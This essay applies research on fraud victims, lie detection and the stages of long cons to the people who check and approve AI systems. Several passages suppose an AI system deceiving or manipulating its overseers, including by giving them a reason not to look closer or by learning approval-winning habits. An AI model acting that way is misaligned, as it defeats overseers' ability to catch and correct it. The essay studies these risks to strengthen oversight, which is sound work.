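# What research on fraud victims teaches about resisting manipulation by capable AI systems

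## Fraud, confidence games and the people who oversee AI systems

Fraud is the deliberate deception of people to take their money or information. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, adopts a definition in which swindlers promise goods, services or financial benefits that do not exist or that they never meant to provide, and it uses "fraud" and "scam" interchangeably. A confidence game, or con, is a fraud in which the swindler first wins the victim's trust (the "confidence" of the name) and then uses it.

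Psychologists and criminologists have studied who falls for fraud, how swindlers operate and what makes victims stop. Their findings may also apply to the people whom companies and public bodies now assign to check AI systems. Some of these systems converse fluently, answer objections and work with the same person for months. If such a system misled the person checking it, whether on purpose or as a side effect of its training, that person would be in a position much like a fraud victim's. How far the similarity holds matters to anyone who trains these people, moves them between systems or has to notice when their judgment is getting worse.

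### Short cons and long cons

A short con is over within minutes, hours or days, and it usually relies on urgency or fear. Hanoch and colleagues open their review with the case of Charlotte Cowles, a journalist who sometimes writes about finance. A caller who claimed to work for Amazon told her about suspicious activity on her account, and knew her date of birth and the last four digits of her social security number. The caller passed her to a supposed federal official, who said there were warrants for her arrest in two states. He passed her to "Michael", supposedly of the CIA, who promised that her savings would be safe as long as she spoke to nobody and did as he said. She withdrew $50,000 and gave it to his associate.

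A long con builds trust for weeks, months or years before the main loss. Investment fraud, which sells a stake in something worthless or non-existent, can be a short con or a long one. A Ponzi scheme is a fake investment that pays earlier investors with later investors' money, so it looks sound while new money comes in. In a romance scam, the swindler fakes a relationship and then asks for money. Romance baiting uses a fake friendship or romance to lead the victim into a fake investment. Many people call it "pig butchering", but INTERPOL (2024), the international police organisation, prefers "romance baiting". It reports that organised crime groups use victims of human trafficking to carry out these scams.

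Estimates of the scale of fraud vary widely by source. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, about half of it to investment scams. Most victims, however, never tell a federal agency. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, put the year's losses at about $68 billion. Six percent of adults said a scammer had taken money from them in 2025. The problem is at least as bad outside the United States. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026), which covers 58,900 adults in 42 markets, found that 9 percent had lost money within twelve months.

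The median loss Gallup found was only $500, but the mean was $5,578, because a few frauds cost their victims tens of thousands of dollars. Those few are more instructive for AI oversight, where the errors people worry about most are also rare and very harmful.

### Getting people to believe, and getting them to act

Hanoch and colleagues divide the swindler's work into making the victim believe a story and getting the victim to act on it, by sending money, giving up a password or clicking a link. Experiments on lying mostly measure only the first task, since they just ask people whether a statement is true.

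A person can manage one of these tasks and fail at another. One young woman whom Gallup interviewed was trying to re-register her car on what turned out to be a fake government website. She hesitated when it asked for her bank details, then remembered that she had paid for a registration that way before and went ahead. Another woman got a call from swindlers who posed as a veterinary clinic treating her missing cat. She did question the story, but only by asking the swindlers themselves. "Every question I asked, they had the perfect answer for that question," she told Gallup, and the answers slowly removed her doubts.

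Because a fraud involves two tasks, it can be stopped in two places. Someone can recognise the story as false, or a safeguard can block the act, as when a bank holds the transfer. Blocking the act works even when the victim fully believes the story.

### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Much of the influence people have on one another is legitimate, such as rational persuasion, which offers true facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning by using false beliefs, pressure or the listener's weaknesses.

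Persuasion can be manipulative even when every statement is true. A salesman who describes a fund's three good years and leaves out the seven bad ones has said nothing untrue, but his customer still comes away with a false belief. A deadline is a fair reason to hurry if it is real and the buyer can confirm it, but it is manipulative if the seller invented it to stop her phoning her brother first. A rough test is to ask what would happen if the listener had more time, a second opinion and access to the facts. A sound argument should still hold up, whereas a manipulative one usually works only if at least one of these is missing.

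The distinction matters for oversight because the people who check AI systems have to stay open to persuasion, so they should not aim to be immune to influence. An AI system that asks permission to delete a directory may have a good reason, and a checker who refuses every request blocks useful work along with harmful work.

Unlike fraud, which is intentional by definition, manipulation as the term is used here does not require intent. A system that learns from human approval could pick up habits that win approval by bypassing people's reasoning, without anything that could properly be called a plan to deceive. The people it manipulated would be no better off than if it had planned to deceive them.

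### Who the overseers are

An overseer is a person whose job is to check, grade, approve or stop what an AI system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

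Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers and others monitor the system's behaviour across many cases and redesign or retrain it if it goes wrong. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

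At the end of 2026, several groups of people oversee AI systems. At the companies that build them, raters grade or compare a model's answers, and developers use the results in training. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. Other staff approve or refuse the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Outside assessors examine models for independent organisations or governments.

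In other workplaces, overseers often used to do the task themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift and reports on workshops that examined how experts handle it. Computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exam exercises with 41 answers each, which leaves under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Time limits vary in real jobs, but wherever machines produce work faster than people can read it, overseers have to choose between checking everything badly and checking part of it well.

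For an overseer, the equivalent of sending money is a decision:

- An approver lets an agent run a command that destroys or leaks data.
- An evaluator passes a model that ought to have failed, or accepts an innocent explanation for a suspicious result.
- A rater gives the top mark to a confident wrong answer, and training then makes such answers more common.
- Someone in charge of accounts grants an agent a password or a network connection that its task does not need.
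- An outside assessor signs a reassuring report.

Faas and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct (which someone exhausted or drunk lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. A manipulated overseer may still have the stop button but not press it, because they have a false belief instead of the knowledge they need, or because pressure or a pleasant working relationship has weakened their motivation.

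Overseers are in one respect worse placed than the targets of fraud. Someone who ignores a swindler's call keeps their money, so doing nothing is safe. But when an overseer of a running AI system does nothing, the system keeps running, so a deceiver only needs to give the overseer a reason not to look more closely. Doing nothing becomes safe again if the system can't proceed without explicit approval, which is a good argument for requiring approval in high-stakes cases.

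### The truth default and the detection of lies

People believe what others tell them unless something gives them a reason not to. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, calls this the truth default. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), he argues that doubt takes effort and needs a trigger, such as a contradiction or an obvious motive to lie. Without a trigger, he says, people detect almost no lies in real time. In his favourite example, research assistants in psychology experiments often pose as participants, and the real participants almost never suspect them. Levine doesn't regard the default as a defect, because most communication is honest and trust usually does little harm.

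People do better when asked outright whether a statement is a lie, though not by much. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged the truth of statements by strangers. The judges were right 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of the truths and 47 percent of the lies. Results were fairly uniform, with fewer than one group in seven averaging above 60 percent and the best reaching 73. Bond and DePaulo caution against dismissing this as no ability at all, since by the usual standardised measure the effect is larger than most effects in social psychology. That is a fair point about psychology, but 54 percent accuracy is close to useless for someone who has to decide a single case.

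The overall score also depends on how much of the material is honest. If *h* is the share of honest statements, a judge with these average rates gets

0.61 × *h* + 0.47 × (1 − *h*)

of them right. In the experiments *h* was usually one half, which gives 54 percent. Suppose instead, with an invented number, that 99 out of every 100 reports from an AI agent are honest. The same judge now scores about 61 percent, and still misses more than half of the lies. An overseer's overall accuracy therefore gives little indication of whether they would catch a deception.

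More suspicion does not fix this. Bond and DePaulo found that the groups who caught more lies also misjudged more truths (a correlation of −0.53), so the groups differed much more in how readily they called something a lie than in skill. Levine reports the same trade-off in experiments that made people suspicious. Their accuracy on lies rose, their accuracy on truths fell, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Stel and colleagues (2020) made a stronger claim, that distrust leads people to rate truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. Levine doubts this, and hundreds of earlier results support him. The signs that people look for, such as averted eyes, are mostly uninformative, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it.

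Working in a job that requires suspicion does not seem to help much either. Bond and DePaulo's data included 2,842 people whose occupations supposedly make them good at catching liars, and they did no better than everyone else.

These findings come from a narrow task, though. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had received training, knew the speaker, or could use aids such as polygraph records. Levine argues that people outside the laboratory catch lies differently, by checking facts, considering motives and comparing the story with what they already know, and that when they can do so they are much more accurate than the experiments suggest. An overseer can often do the same by reading the log of what an agent did or by running a test again. The 54 percent figure is probably a fair guide to how accurately an overseer can judge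 an AI system's own account of its work by the impression it makes, but not if the overseer checks the account against independent records.

### From victims to overseers

There are decent reasons to expect few findings about fraud victims to carry over to people who oversee AI systems. Most victims were not expecting a lie when the fraud began, whereas an overseer's job is to doubt. Overseers also usually have records, tools and colleagues, and they are not staking their savings or hoping for a marriage.

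But if doubt takes effort, as Levine holds, a trigger seems unlikely to still work at the thousandth harmless request. An overseer also has good reason to trust a system more over time, because most of what it does is fine. And some victims did check. One woman in Gallup's interviews looked up the company's website and its employees' LinkedIn profiles before she applied for a freelance job. The job was fake, and the swindlers had prepared that evidence as well as the story.

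A finding about fraud victims seems likely to apply to people who oversee AI systems if it depends on how people weigh messages, come to trust a partner or defend a decision they have already made, because overseers do all of that at work. It seems less likely to apply if it depends on loneliness, debt or the hope of getting rich. Many findings depend on both kinds of factor, including the most basic ones, about who gets deceived.

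## Who gets deceived

Researchers have tested the popular belief that fraud victims are old, lonely and bad with money, and their findings on each trait depend heavily on how they counted victims.

To lose money to fraud, a person has to be approached, respond and then pay. Basaran Sahin, Parker and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,500 American adults on all three steps in *Patterns in Fraud Awareness*. Seventy-two percent said a fraudster had targeted them at some point. Of those, 54 percent had interacted with the fraudster, and 34 percent of that group had lost money, which comes to about 13 percent of the whole sample.

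A trait can matter at any of these steps. Rich people might be common among victims because fraudsters approach them more often, even if they are no easier to fool. We could learn little from that about overseers, who deal with an AI system because it is their job. For oversight, we need to know how people respond to attempts to deceive them, but most data on victims don't separate this from how often people are targeted.

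### Age

In most surveys, older people report fewer frauds than younger ones. Hanoch and colleagues cite a 2017 American survey and a European one of nearly 30,000 people, and in both the most frequent victims were aged 35 to 54. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older people are over-represented among victims of online fraud.

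Fraudsters' own records, by contrast, suggest that older people are defrauded more. For *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), Marguerite DeLiema and colleagues merged four databases that federal investigators had seized from mail-fraud businesses, covering 1.33 million Americans who had paid money over 20 years. Victims in their 70s and 80s were 9 percent more likely to be defrauded again than victims in their 50s, and those aged 18 to 29 were 24 percent less likely. Devesh Raval's *Who is Victimized by Fraud?* (2021) used victim lists from 23 consumer protection cases, which ranged from payday loans to weight-loss pills and fake business opportunities, and found more victims per head in older communities.

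The usual explanation is that surveys and complaints miss older victims. People can't report a fraud they haven't noticed, and some who notice keep quiet out of shame or fear of losing control of their finances. Studies that exclude people with dementia miss more. Under-reporting is common at all ages. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found that victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in only about 45 percent of cases, and far fewer complaints reach an official database. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) compared complaints with victim lists in nine cases and found between 0.35 and 144 complaints per 1,000 victims. The four cases with the highest rates all had average losses of about $500 or more.

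But the same comparison gives little evidence that older victims stay silent. If they did, older areas should produce fewer complaints per victim, yet Raval estimated that doubling an area's median age lowers this ratio by only 4 percent, which he could not distinguish from zero. His method can detect silence where it is widespread, since the ratio fell by 61 percent as the share of black residents rose from none to all. These estimates compare areas, so older victims might still complain less than their neighbours. But in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (2019), Raval found that older communities also file more complaints per head.

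There are also more mundane reasons for the disagreement. Mail scams reach people who read and answer their post. The seized databases contain only people who had already paid once, so the age comparison covers repeat victims and doesn't show who falls for a first fraud. Raval's victim lists are matched to zip codes, and a fraud that finds many victims in neighbourhoods with older residents may not have older victims.

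Experiments avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same offer. In *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams*, Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021) showed five pandemic-related scam offers to 210 people aged 18 to 84. The oldest group saw less benefit in the offers than the younger groups, but Nolte and colleagues found no age difference in willingness to act on them. People in their seventies who join online research panels are probably sharper and more used to the internet than most people their age, so this result is weak evidence about the frailest older people.

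Older victims tend to lose more money. In 2024, the median loss in complaints to the FTC was $1,450 for people aged 80 and over, compared with $450 to $500 for those aged 20 to 59. Overall, the evidence suggests that old age without cognitive decline does not make people much easier to deceive.

### A field test on 644 older adults

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) ran a much more realistic test in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. Their subjects belonged to a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area and had a mean age of 86. The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and, without warning the subjects, contacted them by post, email and telephone about suspicious activity on their Social Security and Medicare files. A live agent tried to reach each of them twice.

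Of the 644 people, 441 neither answered the phone nor called in. Of the 203 who spoke to an agent, 97 were sceptical and gave no information. Yu and colleagues classed the other 106 as "converted", meaning they showed no scepticism, confirmed details of their account or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Nearly three-quarters of these 106 gave some personal information.

Sixteen percent of the sample converted, but the rate was 52 percent among those who spoke to an agent. Most of the 441 people who didn't convert never took the call. They hadn't seen through the deception, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had spoken to an agent.

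The researchers already had years of data on these people and found no significant differences between the groups in age, sex, education, income, loneliness, depressive symptoms or general trust. The sceptics scored higher on financial literacy, answering 80 percent of the questions correctly against 73 percent for the converted. Fewer of them had dementia (4 percent against 14 percent). But only 15 of the 106 converted had dementia, and when Yu and colleagues excluded everyone with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant. The converted still knew less about scams, which raises the question of whether teaching people about scams would help.

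Everyone in the test was at least 64, so it could hardly show how old people compare with young ones. No one lost money, and the test used an invented agency, which is less convincing than a real one. Still, it is one of the few studies where researchers watched people respond to a deception they believed was real. Most of the traits in the popular picture of victims made no detectable difference.

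### Income, sex and the type of fraud

In 2010 AARP, an American organisation for older people, surveyed 723 fraud victims and 1,509 members of the public. Investment-fraud victims were more likely than the public to be male, married and college-educated, and to earn at least $50,000. Lottery-fraud victims were more likely to be single, and less likely to have a college education or to earn that much. A profile of the average victim would therefore describe neither group well.

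In 2016, a second AARP survey compared 214 known investment-fraud victims with 814 ordinary investors. Forty-two percent of the victims made five or more investment decisions a year, compared with 11 percent of the ordinary investors, and 58 percent received at least one investment sales call a month, compared with 32 percent. The victims were also more likely to count acquiring money among life's most important achievements (60 percent versus 41 percent) and to think that the most profitable returns often come from unregulated investments (48 percent versus 30 percent).

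Exposure must explain some of this, since people who take more sales calls and make more investments have more chances to meet a swindler. Being defrauded could also lead to more calls, because fraudsters sell one another lists of people who have paid before.

The evidence on income is also hard to interpret. Hanoch and colleagues cite British figures in which people from households with £50,000 or more were almost twice as likely to report fraud as those from households below £10,000. Swindlers have more to gain from the higher-income group. But people who could not cover a $2,000 emergency were also more likely to fall for get-rich-quick offers. Being short of money could make such offers more tempting, or the fraud could have left them short of money.

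Neither sex is clearly easier to deceive. In a sample that included more than 1,000 fraud victims, Monica Whitty, a psychologist who studies online romance scams, found that women more often fell for consumer scams and men for investment scams. Coluccia and colleagues' review of romance-scam research found that women were at greater risk, but when Koning and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 people in the Netherlands, men were more likely to report dating fraud.

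Whitty also found that impulsive people are at greater risk from romance scams and from online fraud in general. The online fraud victims she studied tended to be better educated and more inclined to seek excitement. An educated, impulsive person is very different from the popular picture of a fraud victim, and could well be on a team of evaluators.

### Education and financial literacy

The evidence on whether financial literacy protects people from financial fraud is conflicting. Three teams analysed the same large survey of Chinese households and got different results. Wei and colleagues found that people with more financial literacy were better at detecting fraud. Du and Chen looked at who had actually been defrauded, and found more victims at the low and high ends of the literacy scale. Fan and Yu found that higher literacy predicted more victimisation. In Spain, Rey-Ares and colleagues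 found that financially literate people met more fraudulent offers and were no better protected against them. Among older Americans in the 2016 Health and Retirement Study, DeLiema and colleagues found no relationship between financial literacy and victimisation, although better-educated people were defrauded in investments at higher rates.

Separating people's exposure to fraud from their response to it helps make sense of the results. Education and literacy usually help a little when researchers give everyone the same offer, but the advantage often disappears or reverses when they count real victims. *Call to Claim your Prize* (Wood, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports sweepstakes experiments of the first kind. The researchers wrote a prize letter based on 25 real scam letters that had worked, and asked 211 American adults, recruited online, how likely they were to call the "activation number".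 They had expected 5 to 10 percent to be willing, but 49 percent were.

Naming well-known shops in the letter, rather than an anonymous vendor, as the source of the recipient's details had no detectable effect on willingness to call, and neither did setting a firm deadline. Numeracy and loneliness did not predict willingness either. Better-educated people were less willing, but education accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation, compared with 28 percent for how risky people thought the offer was and 41 percent for how beneficial they thought it was. In a second experiment with 291 people, Wood and colleagues added an activation fee of $0, $5 or $100. Fees reduced willingness, but about a quarter of participants overall would still have called.

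The risk and benefit ratings are less informative than they look. Someone who has just said they would call a number will naturally rate calling it as worthwhile, so the ratings may partly reflect the decision rather than the reasons for it. Participants were also paid 50 cents to answer a hypothetical question, which is much easier than sending money to a stranger.

The pattern has exceptions. Better-educated participants in the COVID-19 study were more willing to respond, and less educated people did better in a phishing experiment by Butavicius and colleagues. But if the pattern broadly holds, educated people probably appear so often among investment-fraud victims mainly because they have money to invest and receive more offers.

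Another reason is that the knowledge is often irrelevant to the fraud. Financial literacy tests cover interest rates, inflation and spreading risk, none of which helps someone decide whether a caller is really from the police. Similarly, an engineer overseeing a model may understand how it was trained, but that knowledge may not help them judge whether its explanation for a failed test is true.

### Is overconfidence to blame?

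Hanoch and colleagues suggest that education and financial knowledge give people false confidence, so they lower their guard. This can explain the weak protection only if educated people are more confident without being correspondingly better at spotting deception, and if that confidence makes them easier to deceive. The effect of education should also shrink when researchers compare people who are equally confident.

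There is some evidence for the first two. Martínez-Costa and colleagues found that better-educated people were more confident about detecting misinformation, but their confidence did not match their performance. Scheibe and colleagues found that confident older adults were more likely to believe deceptive telemarketing pitches. Gamble and colleagues, using data from the same Chicago project as Yu, found that people who overrated their own financial knowledge were more susceptible to scams. But each study examined only one link, and the first concerned misinformation, not fraud. None tested whether confidence accounts for the effect of education.

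The pilot study for *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of worldviews and fraud, found no relation between victimisation and general self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can cope with difficulties. This is only weak evidence against the overconfidence theory, because confidence is overconfidence only when it exceeds a person's actual skill. Being defrauded probably also reduces people's confidence, which would hide the effect in any survey taken afterwards.

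Overconfidence is likely a real risk, then, but exposure explains the puzzle about education more simply. One form of overconfidence is particularly relevant to oversight. In a later sweepstakes study by Wood and colleagues, one participant suspected a scam but reasoned that calling was low-risk because the other side would have no information unless the caller gave it to them. This participant was overconfident about being able to talk to a scammer without coming to harm. An evaluator takes the same risk if they suspect a model is deceiving them but keep questioning it because they believe they can stay in control of the conversation.

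### Impulsiveness, loneliness and beliefs

Impulsiveness, or low self-control, is the trait here most consistently linked to victimisation. Hanoch and colleagues cite evidence for this link from Whitty's work, from more than 11,000 internet users, and from a survey of more than 6,000 people in the Netherlands, though at least one experiment found no such effect. The link makes sense, since a short con works by getting people to act before they think.

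The evidence linking loneliness to being deceived is weaker than people often assume. Loneliness made no difference in the sweepstakes experiments or the Chicago field test. But neither offered companionship, so loneliness may still matter in romance scams, which use companionship to lure victims.

*Exposed to Scams* also reports on the beliefs of 3,087 American adults, 19 percent of whom had lost money to a scam within a year. The rate was 25 percent among the quarter who believed most strongly that one person's gain is another's loss, and 14 percent among the quarter who believed it least. People who saw the world as unfair also reported more fraud, while deference to authority made no difference. Being cheated may have made people more cynical, so these results don't show that cynics are easier to cheat.

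### Stable traits and passing states

Daniel, a 46-year-old dentist whose story Hanoch and colleagues tell, was driving when the local police number appeared on his phone. The caller said that he had missed jury duty and that officers were coming to arrest him. A month earlier, Daniel had put a jury summons aside while rushing to a patient and forgotten it. He bought $400 of gift cards and read out the codes. When he went back for another $400, a shop assistant told him to hang up.

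Daniel was deceived when he was distracted and frightened, by a story that happened to match something he felt guilty about. None of his traits would have marked him as a likely victim. DeLiema, Volker and Worley heard many similar accounts when they interviewed victims of gift-card scams. The calls had come when people were busy at work, just waking up, short of money, rushing to an appointment or under the influence of drugs. *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* (2026), from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes two psychologists, Jacob Stanley and David Smith, who want researchers to study how circumstances "create exploitable moments" instead of drawing up static profiles of people at risk.

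The best argument for this view is that the traits explain so little. If education accounts for 3 percent of the variation in one experiment, and age, income and loneliness account for no detectable amount in another, something else must explain most of the variation. This view also explains how someone can delete a hundred scam emails and fall for the next one.

But the interviews include only victims. Many people are busy or half asleep when a swindler calls, and without knowing how many of them hang up, we can't tell how much haste and distraction add to the risk. Victims also have reason to blame haste rather than give a less flattering explanation. Few experiments have manipulated people's emotional state and measured the result.

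The trait view has better long-term evidence, at least for cognition. In the Chicago project, Boyle and colleagues followed more than 420 older adults without dementia for about five and a half years, and those whose cognition declined faster were more susceptible to scams. Modic and Lea found that low self-control predicted both past and future compliance with scams. It is also hard to explain by bad timing alone why some people pay one fraudster after another, although the resale of victims' names is part of the reason.

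The two views are compatible, since an impulsive person may need less pressure before acting without thought. The balance between them probably differs between populations. Some people in their eighties have dementia and others do not, so a stable trait can explain a lot. Overseers are mostly working-age adults who have passed a hiring process, so they differ less in cognition, and temporary states should matter relatively more. Nobody seems to have tested this inference on overseers, but it is useful in practice because an employer can change deadlines, workloads and night shifts much more easily than a reviewer's temperament.

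### Choosing overseers

Age, sex, income and education would be of little help to an organisation choosing overseers who are hard to deceive. Overseers need technical knowledge, but financial literacy has not reliably protected people from fraud, so technical knowledge should not be assumed to protect overseers from deception. The organisation should also give no weight to a candidate's confidence that nobody could fool them.

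The Financial Exploitation Vulnerability Scale, a questionnaire for older adults by the psychologist Peter Lichtenberg and his colleagues, shows roughly how well a good psychological test can distinguish victims from non-victims. Its area under the curve is 0.80. If you pick at random one person who has suffered financial exploitation and one who has not, the scale rates the first as more vulnerable 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

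That is respectable for a questionnaire. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply to become overseers and 10 percent of them are unusually easy to manipulate. The test flags 75 percent of these (its sensitivity) and passes 70 percent of the others (its specificity), which is about typical for a test with an area of 0.80.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 75 | 25 | 100 |
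| Not vulnerable | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 345 | 655 | 1,000 |

Only 75 of the 345 flagged candidates, or about 22 percent, are vulnerable. The other 270 are false positives, and there are so many because few candidates are vulnerable to begin with. The test does help, since the share of vulnerable people falls from 10 percent of all candidates to just under 4 percent of those who pass. But the organisation has turned away 270 suitable people, and 25 vulnerable ones have still passed. If it then treats everyone who passed as resistant to manipulation, it may be worse off than if it had never tested anyone.

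A real screen for overseers would probably perform worse than this. The scale concerns older people and their own money, and no comparable test exists for staff who check AI systems. Job candidates also have an incentive to give the answers that look best, which research participants mostly lack. And a test taken in calm conditions misses whatever risk comes from being tired, hurried or worried during an attempted deception.

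Testing candidates on a sample of the work seems more promising. An organisation could give them realistic cases under the time pressure of the real job, each with an explanation from an AI system. Most of the explanations would be honest and some would be deceptive. The organisation would have to score both the deceptions candidates miss and the honest explanations they reject, since otherwise a candidate could pass by distrusting everything. A handful of planted deceptions would still give only a rough estimate of anyone's ability. The organisation could reasonably use the test to rule out people who do very badly, but not to justify trusting the top scorer to work alone.

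## How a long con builds trust and uses it

What swindlers do probably explains much of why people fall for fraud, and in a long con they do a great deal before asking for serious money. Several researchers have divided this work into stages, based on what swindlers, victims and workers in scam compounds told them.

### Models of the long con

The classic account is *The Big Con* (1940) by David Maurer, an American linguist who studied the slang of professional criminals and learned their methods from them. The swindlers he describes worked in teams. A "roper" befriended a rich traveller and brought him to an "insideman", who claimed to have a dishonest but certain way to win, such as advance knowledge of race results. The team let the victim win a bet, sent him home for as much money as he could raise, and took it from him in a fake betting shop full of accomplices.

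*The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013) describes the stages of the romance scam, based on long interviews with 20 victims, 16 of whom had lost money. *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) also draws on 200 posts from a victims' website and an interview with a British police investigator who had spent four years on these cases.

Two recent studies divide romance baiting into stages. Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, interviewed 26 victims and found seven stages. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of whom had been trafficked there. They use three stages.

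| | Maurer | Whitty (2013) | Oak and Shafiq | Gressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a victim | Putting the mark up | Victim seeks a partner and meets an ideal profile | Lure | Hook |
| Building trust | Playing the con, roping | Grooming | Bond | Line |
| Making the offer and giving a taste of success | Telling the tale, the convincer | No equivalent | Bait, feed | Sinker |
| Taking the money | The breakdown, the send, the touch | Sting, continuation, in a few cases sexual abuse | Squeeze | Sinker |
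| Afterwards | The blow-off, the fix | Repeat victimisation | Cut, encore | Swindlers abandon the victim |

The stages differ somewhat between models, but friendship comes before money in all of them. In every model of investment fraud, the victim also makes a small gain before the large loss. This agreement is some evidence that the sequence is accurate, because Maurer learned it from swindlers and Oak and Shafiq learned it from victims 85 years later.

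Some of the differences come from the frauds themselves. The romance scam has no payout stage because the promised reward is the relationship, which the swindler can fake for as long as the victim wants only messages. Maurer's victims thought they were joining a crooked scheme, which gave them a reason to keep quiet that most modern victims lack. The three stages in Gressel and colleagues' model follow the way the work is split among staff. In one compound division of about 300 people, 87 percent did the Hook and Line work, and they had to pass the victim to senior staff after winning the victim's trust.

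The models are weaker evidence about what victims think and feel. Huang, Gao and colleagues based the model in *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* (2026) on interviews with 71 victims in Chongqing, China. In their model, victims first believe the swindler, then feel rising fear or desire, and finally lose control over their actions. But the interviews took place after the fraud, when people tend to turn a confusing experience into an orderly story, and Huang and colleagues say the sequence still needs direct testing. In *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı et al. (2026) link theories from psychology and communication research to each stage of romance baiting, but these links are more hypotheses than findings.

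Real cases are also messier than any of the models. Whitty found four different routes through the requests for money alone.

### Finding a victim

Workers in the compounds contact people in bulk, through texts that seem to have reached the wrong number or profiles on dating sites and social media. One trafficked worker told Gressel's team that workers had to get "key information" about the target in the first few conversations, such as their job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The scammers then decided whether to continue with that person.

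Swindlers also design their characters to discourage questions. Another trafficking survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Most men would not ask much about that business, and the role made her seem not to need their money.

At this point the victim has told a chatty new acquaintance a fair amount about their own life, but little else has changed. An outsider reading the messages would see small talk.

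The first visible sign is often a request to move the conversation somewhere private. Whitty found that romance scammers typically declared love within a week or two and asked to leave the dating site for email and instant messages. Workers in scam compounds suggest encrypted apps and give privacy as the reason. According to Gressel and colleagues, the move begins to isolate the victim and takes the conversation out of reach of the platform's safeguards. It clearly makes the scam harder to detect, but no experiment seems to have tested whether it also makes people more compliant. The request is still a weak warning sign, because most genuine couples leave the dating site too.

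### Becoming part of the victim's life

Over the following weeks, the swindler sends frequent personal messages and becomes part of the victim's daily routine. One woman in Whitty's research received a love poem every morning, then a phone call, and spent hours chatting with the man each night. The poems were often plagiarised. In the compounds, trainers gave workers dialogues to copy and paste, and taught them to provide "emotional value" and to use a personality test to manage the victim.

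Victims told Whitty that they had revealed very intimate details, often more than they had told anyone else. Many found the conversations therapeutic. They realised only in hindsight that the other person had revealed much less. By the end of this stage, the victim has a confidant whose opinion matters to them, and the swindler knows what the victim wants and fears.

Friends and relatives could notice that nobody has met the victim's new partner, but the swindler has an explanation, such as a long army deployment or a business trip that has overrun. Each excuse is plausible by itself, so an outsider would have to notice how many there have been. In romance baiting, the swindler also starts to mention successful investments and offers to mentor the victim, so that the later investment offer seems to grow out of the friendship.

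### Small requests

Towards the end of the grooming stage, some of the swindlers in Whitty's study asked for a present, such as perfume or a mobile phone. Whitty thinks they were testing whether the victim would comply. When one victim was reluctant, the swindler sent her a bunch of red roses, and she then agreed to further requests. The roses drew on reciprocity, the feeling that one ought to return a favour.

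The foot-in-the-door technique uses a small request to prepare someone for a larger one. In the best-known experiment, Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. When this was the first request, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. The usual explanation is that people want to act consistently, and someone who has agreed once starts to think of themselves as the kind of person who agrees.

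That result is far from typical. When Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled the experiments that followed, the average effect was small and many studies found none. Small requests could still be very useful to a swindler, because they also identify people who are likely to comply with larger ones. Someone who sends perfume to a stranger abroad was probably already more likely than most to send money. Freedman and Fraser could separate this selection from the effect of the small request itself because they decided at random who got that request first, but researchers can't do so from interviews with victims.

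### The first payout

The swindlers Maurer studied called the victim's first win "the convincer". In romance baiting, the victim makes a modest deposit on a trading platform that the swindlers control and watches the balance rise. No one has invested the money, and the figures on the screen are made up. One trafficked worker had heard that a copy of such a platform, with its source code, cost a little over $200. If the victim asks for some of the money back at this stage, the swindlers often pay it.

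The payout gives the victim evidence that seems independent of the swindler. Before it, they had only a friend's word that the investment works, but now real money has arrived in their bank account. The payout also reassures the people around them, since a worried brother who hears that the withdrawal went through has less to object to. The returns a Ponzi scheme pays to early investors have the same effect.

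Swindlers and victims both report that early payouts are persuasive, and swindlers presumably would not give up the money unless they believed this. But no experiment seems to have measured how much an early payout increases later deposits.

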